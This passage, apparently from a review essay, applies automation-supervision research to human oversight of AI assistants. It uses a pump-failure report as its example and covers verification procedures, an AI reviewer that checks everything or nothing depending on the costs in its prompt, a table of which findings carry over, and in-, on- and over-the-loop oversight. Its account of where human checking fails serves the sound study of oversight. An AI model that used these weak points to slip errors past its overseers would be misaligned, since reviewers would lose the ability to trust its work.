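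The engineer therefore needs a procedure as well as a display. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes that people work out the answer independently, recalculate quantities from the original data, and quote the evidence wherever their answer differs from the one they are checking. Doing this for all 120 claims would take longer than writing the report, so the engineer might give some of the checking to a second AI.

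*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs that another AI had drafted. In almost every review, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, depending on the costs given in the prompt. In one experiment, it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure in 20 cases, and it corrected the figure in all of them. This reviewer missed errors because it didn't look up the relevant lines, whereas the students in the space-capsule study looked at the relevant information without taking it in. An engineer who uses such a reviewer should tell it to check every figure and ask for a record of what it looked up.

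**Recovery.** Suppose the assistant has counted some failures twice because two log formats overlap, and no error message appears. If the engineer finds the mistake before sending the report, she has time to fix it, unlike a pilot in a falling aircraft. But it is hard for her to know how far the mistake has spread, because the failure rate affects the diagnosis, the cost estimate and the recommendation, and she did not build the analysis that connects them. The assistant can redraft the report in minutes, but the new draft may contain new errors. A list of which conclusions depend on which figures would make the correction much easier.

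Engineers learn how pumps fail partly by writing reports like this one. A senior engineer who has diagnosed dozens of failures probably loses little by delegating one more, but a new engineer who delegates the work may never learn to do it. Similarly, the programmers who had AI write their code learned less about how it worked. The company could have new engineers diagnose some failures themselves before seeing the assistant's answer.

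### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People miss rare problems | Fits | A run of correct answers leads users to expect no errors |
| People accept plausible wrong advice, even after looking at the evidence | Fits | False sentences read like true ones |
| Many false or trivial alarms make people respond less | Fits | Permission prompts and routine warnings have a similar effect |
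| Separate tests of people and machines do not predict their joint performance | Fits | A model's score does not show which of its errors users will catch |
| People lose skills, or never acquire them, when a machine does the work | Fits, mainly for learners | The evidence for experts is weak |
| Detection declines during a continuous watch | Needs change | It applies to watching an agent live, but hardly to reading finished work |
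| People confuse an automatic system's modes | Needs change | Products have modes, but nobody can list everything a model might do |
| People recover poorly when they have been out of the loop | Needs change | They often have time, but must reconstruct work they did not do |
| More automation worsens recovery from failure | Needs change | Agents repair some failures themselves, and the claim was uncertain even for older machines |
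| Clumsy automation adds work at busy moments | Needs change | AI may add work to hard tasks, whether or not the user is busy |
| A better mental model makes a better supervisor | Needs change | Knowing how a model works may not help users predict when it will fail |
| Designers can divide the work in advance with a fixed list | Fails | Abilities change with each model, and users choose tasks as they go |
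| Designers can set one warning time for a takeover | Fails | A deletion takes a second, while a flawed analysis may do harm months later |

*READY or Not* (2026) applies the finding about joint testing. It proposes testing a particular combination of people and agent for reliability, cost and the human effort needed for oversight, instead of certifying the agent alone. Companies would have to repeat these tests after major updates because a new model may make different mistakes.

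### When the machine is better than its checker

Bainbridge worried about how operators could check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. That problem now extends beyond control rooms, because most of what an AI assistant writes may draw on more knowledge of the subject than its user has.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 judgments and gets 980 right. A checker spots half of the 20 mistakes but also objects to 49 (5%) of the correct judgments. If the checker's objections always overrule the assistant, the number of errors rises from 20 to 59 (10 missed and 49 introduced). If someone instead investigates each objection, and the evidence always reveals the right answer, the number falls to 10, but this takes 59 investigations. A checker who is less accurate than the assistant can therefore still improve the result, provided that objections lead to an investigation instead of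 automatically overruling the assistant.

This works best when there is good evidence to consult. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people decided whether court cases met specific legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked 24% to 34% faster than people working alone. This doesn't show that they were more accurate than the assistant would have been by itself.

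Checkers may also have information that the machine lacks. Even if the engineer is no better than the assistant at diagnosing pumps, the engineer may remember that a contractor moved one of them last spring and never recorded it, or know that the town can't tolerate a week without water.

People could also stop checking individual decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a person: in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, watching and stepping in for exceptions; and over the loop, setting goals and reviewing overall performance. Someone who can't improve on a single diagnosis can still count how often pumps fail after the recommended repair. They can also put known errors into the logs and see whether the assistant finds them, much as airports add pictures of weapons to X-ray images. To review an agent, a person needs a record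 of its actions as well as its conclusions.

Sellen and Horvitz accept that machines may be more accurate at some tasks, but they want people to remain in charge because someone has to be accountable. Being accountable gives people a reason to check the machine's work without making them able to do it. They also note that "humans often bear the brunt of the blame" when systems are badly designed. An engineer's signature on a report doesn't make it safer if the engineer has neither the time nor the evidence to find a mistake.

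The hardest judgments are ones nobody can check for years, such as whether a new kind of pipe will last fifty years. There may be no document that settles the question, and a second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. A water company could still limit the damage from a wrong judgment by laying the pipe in one district and inspecting it before replacing the rest.
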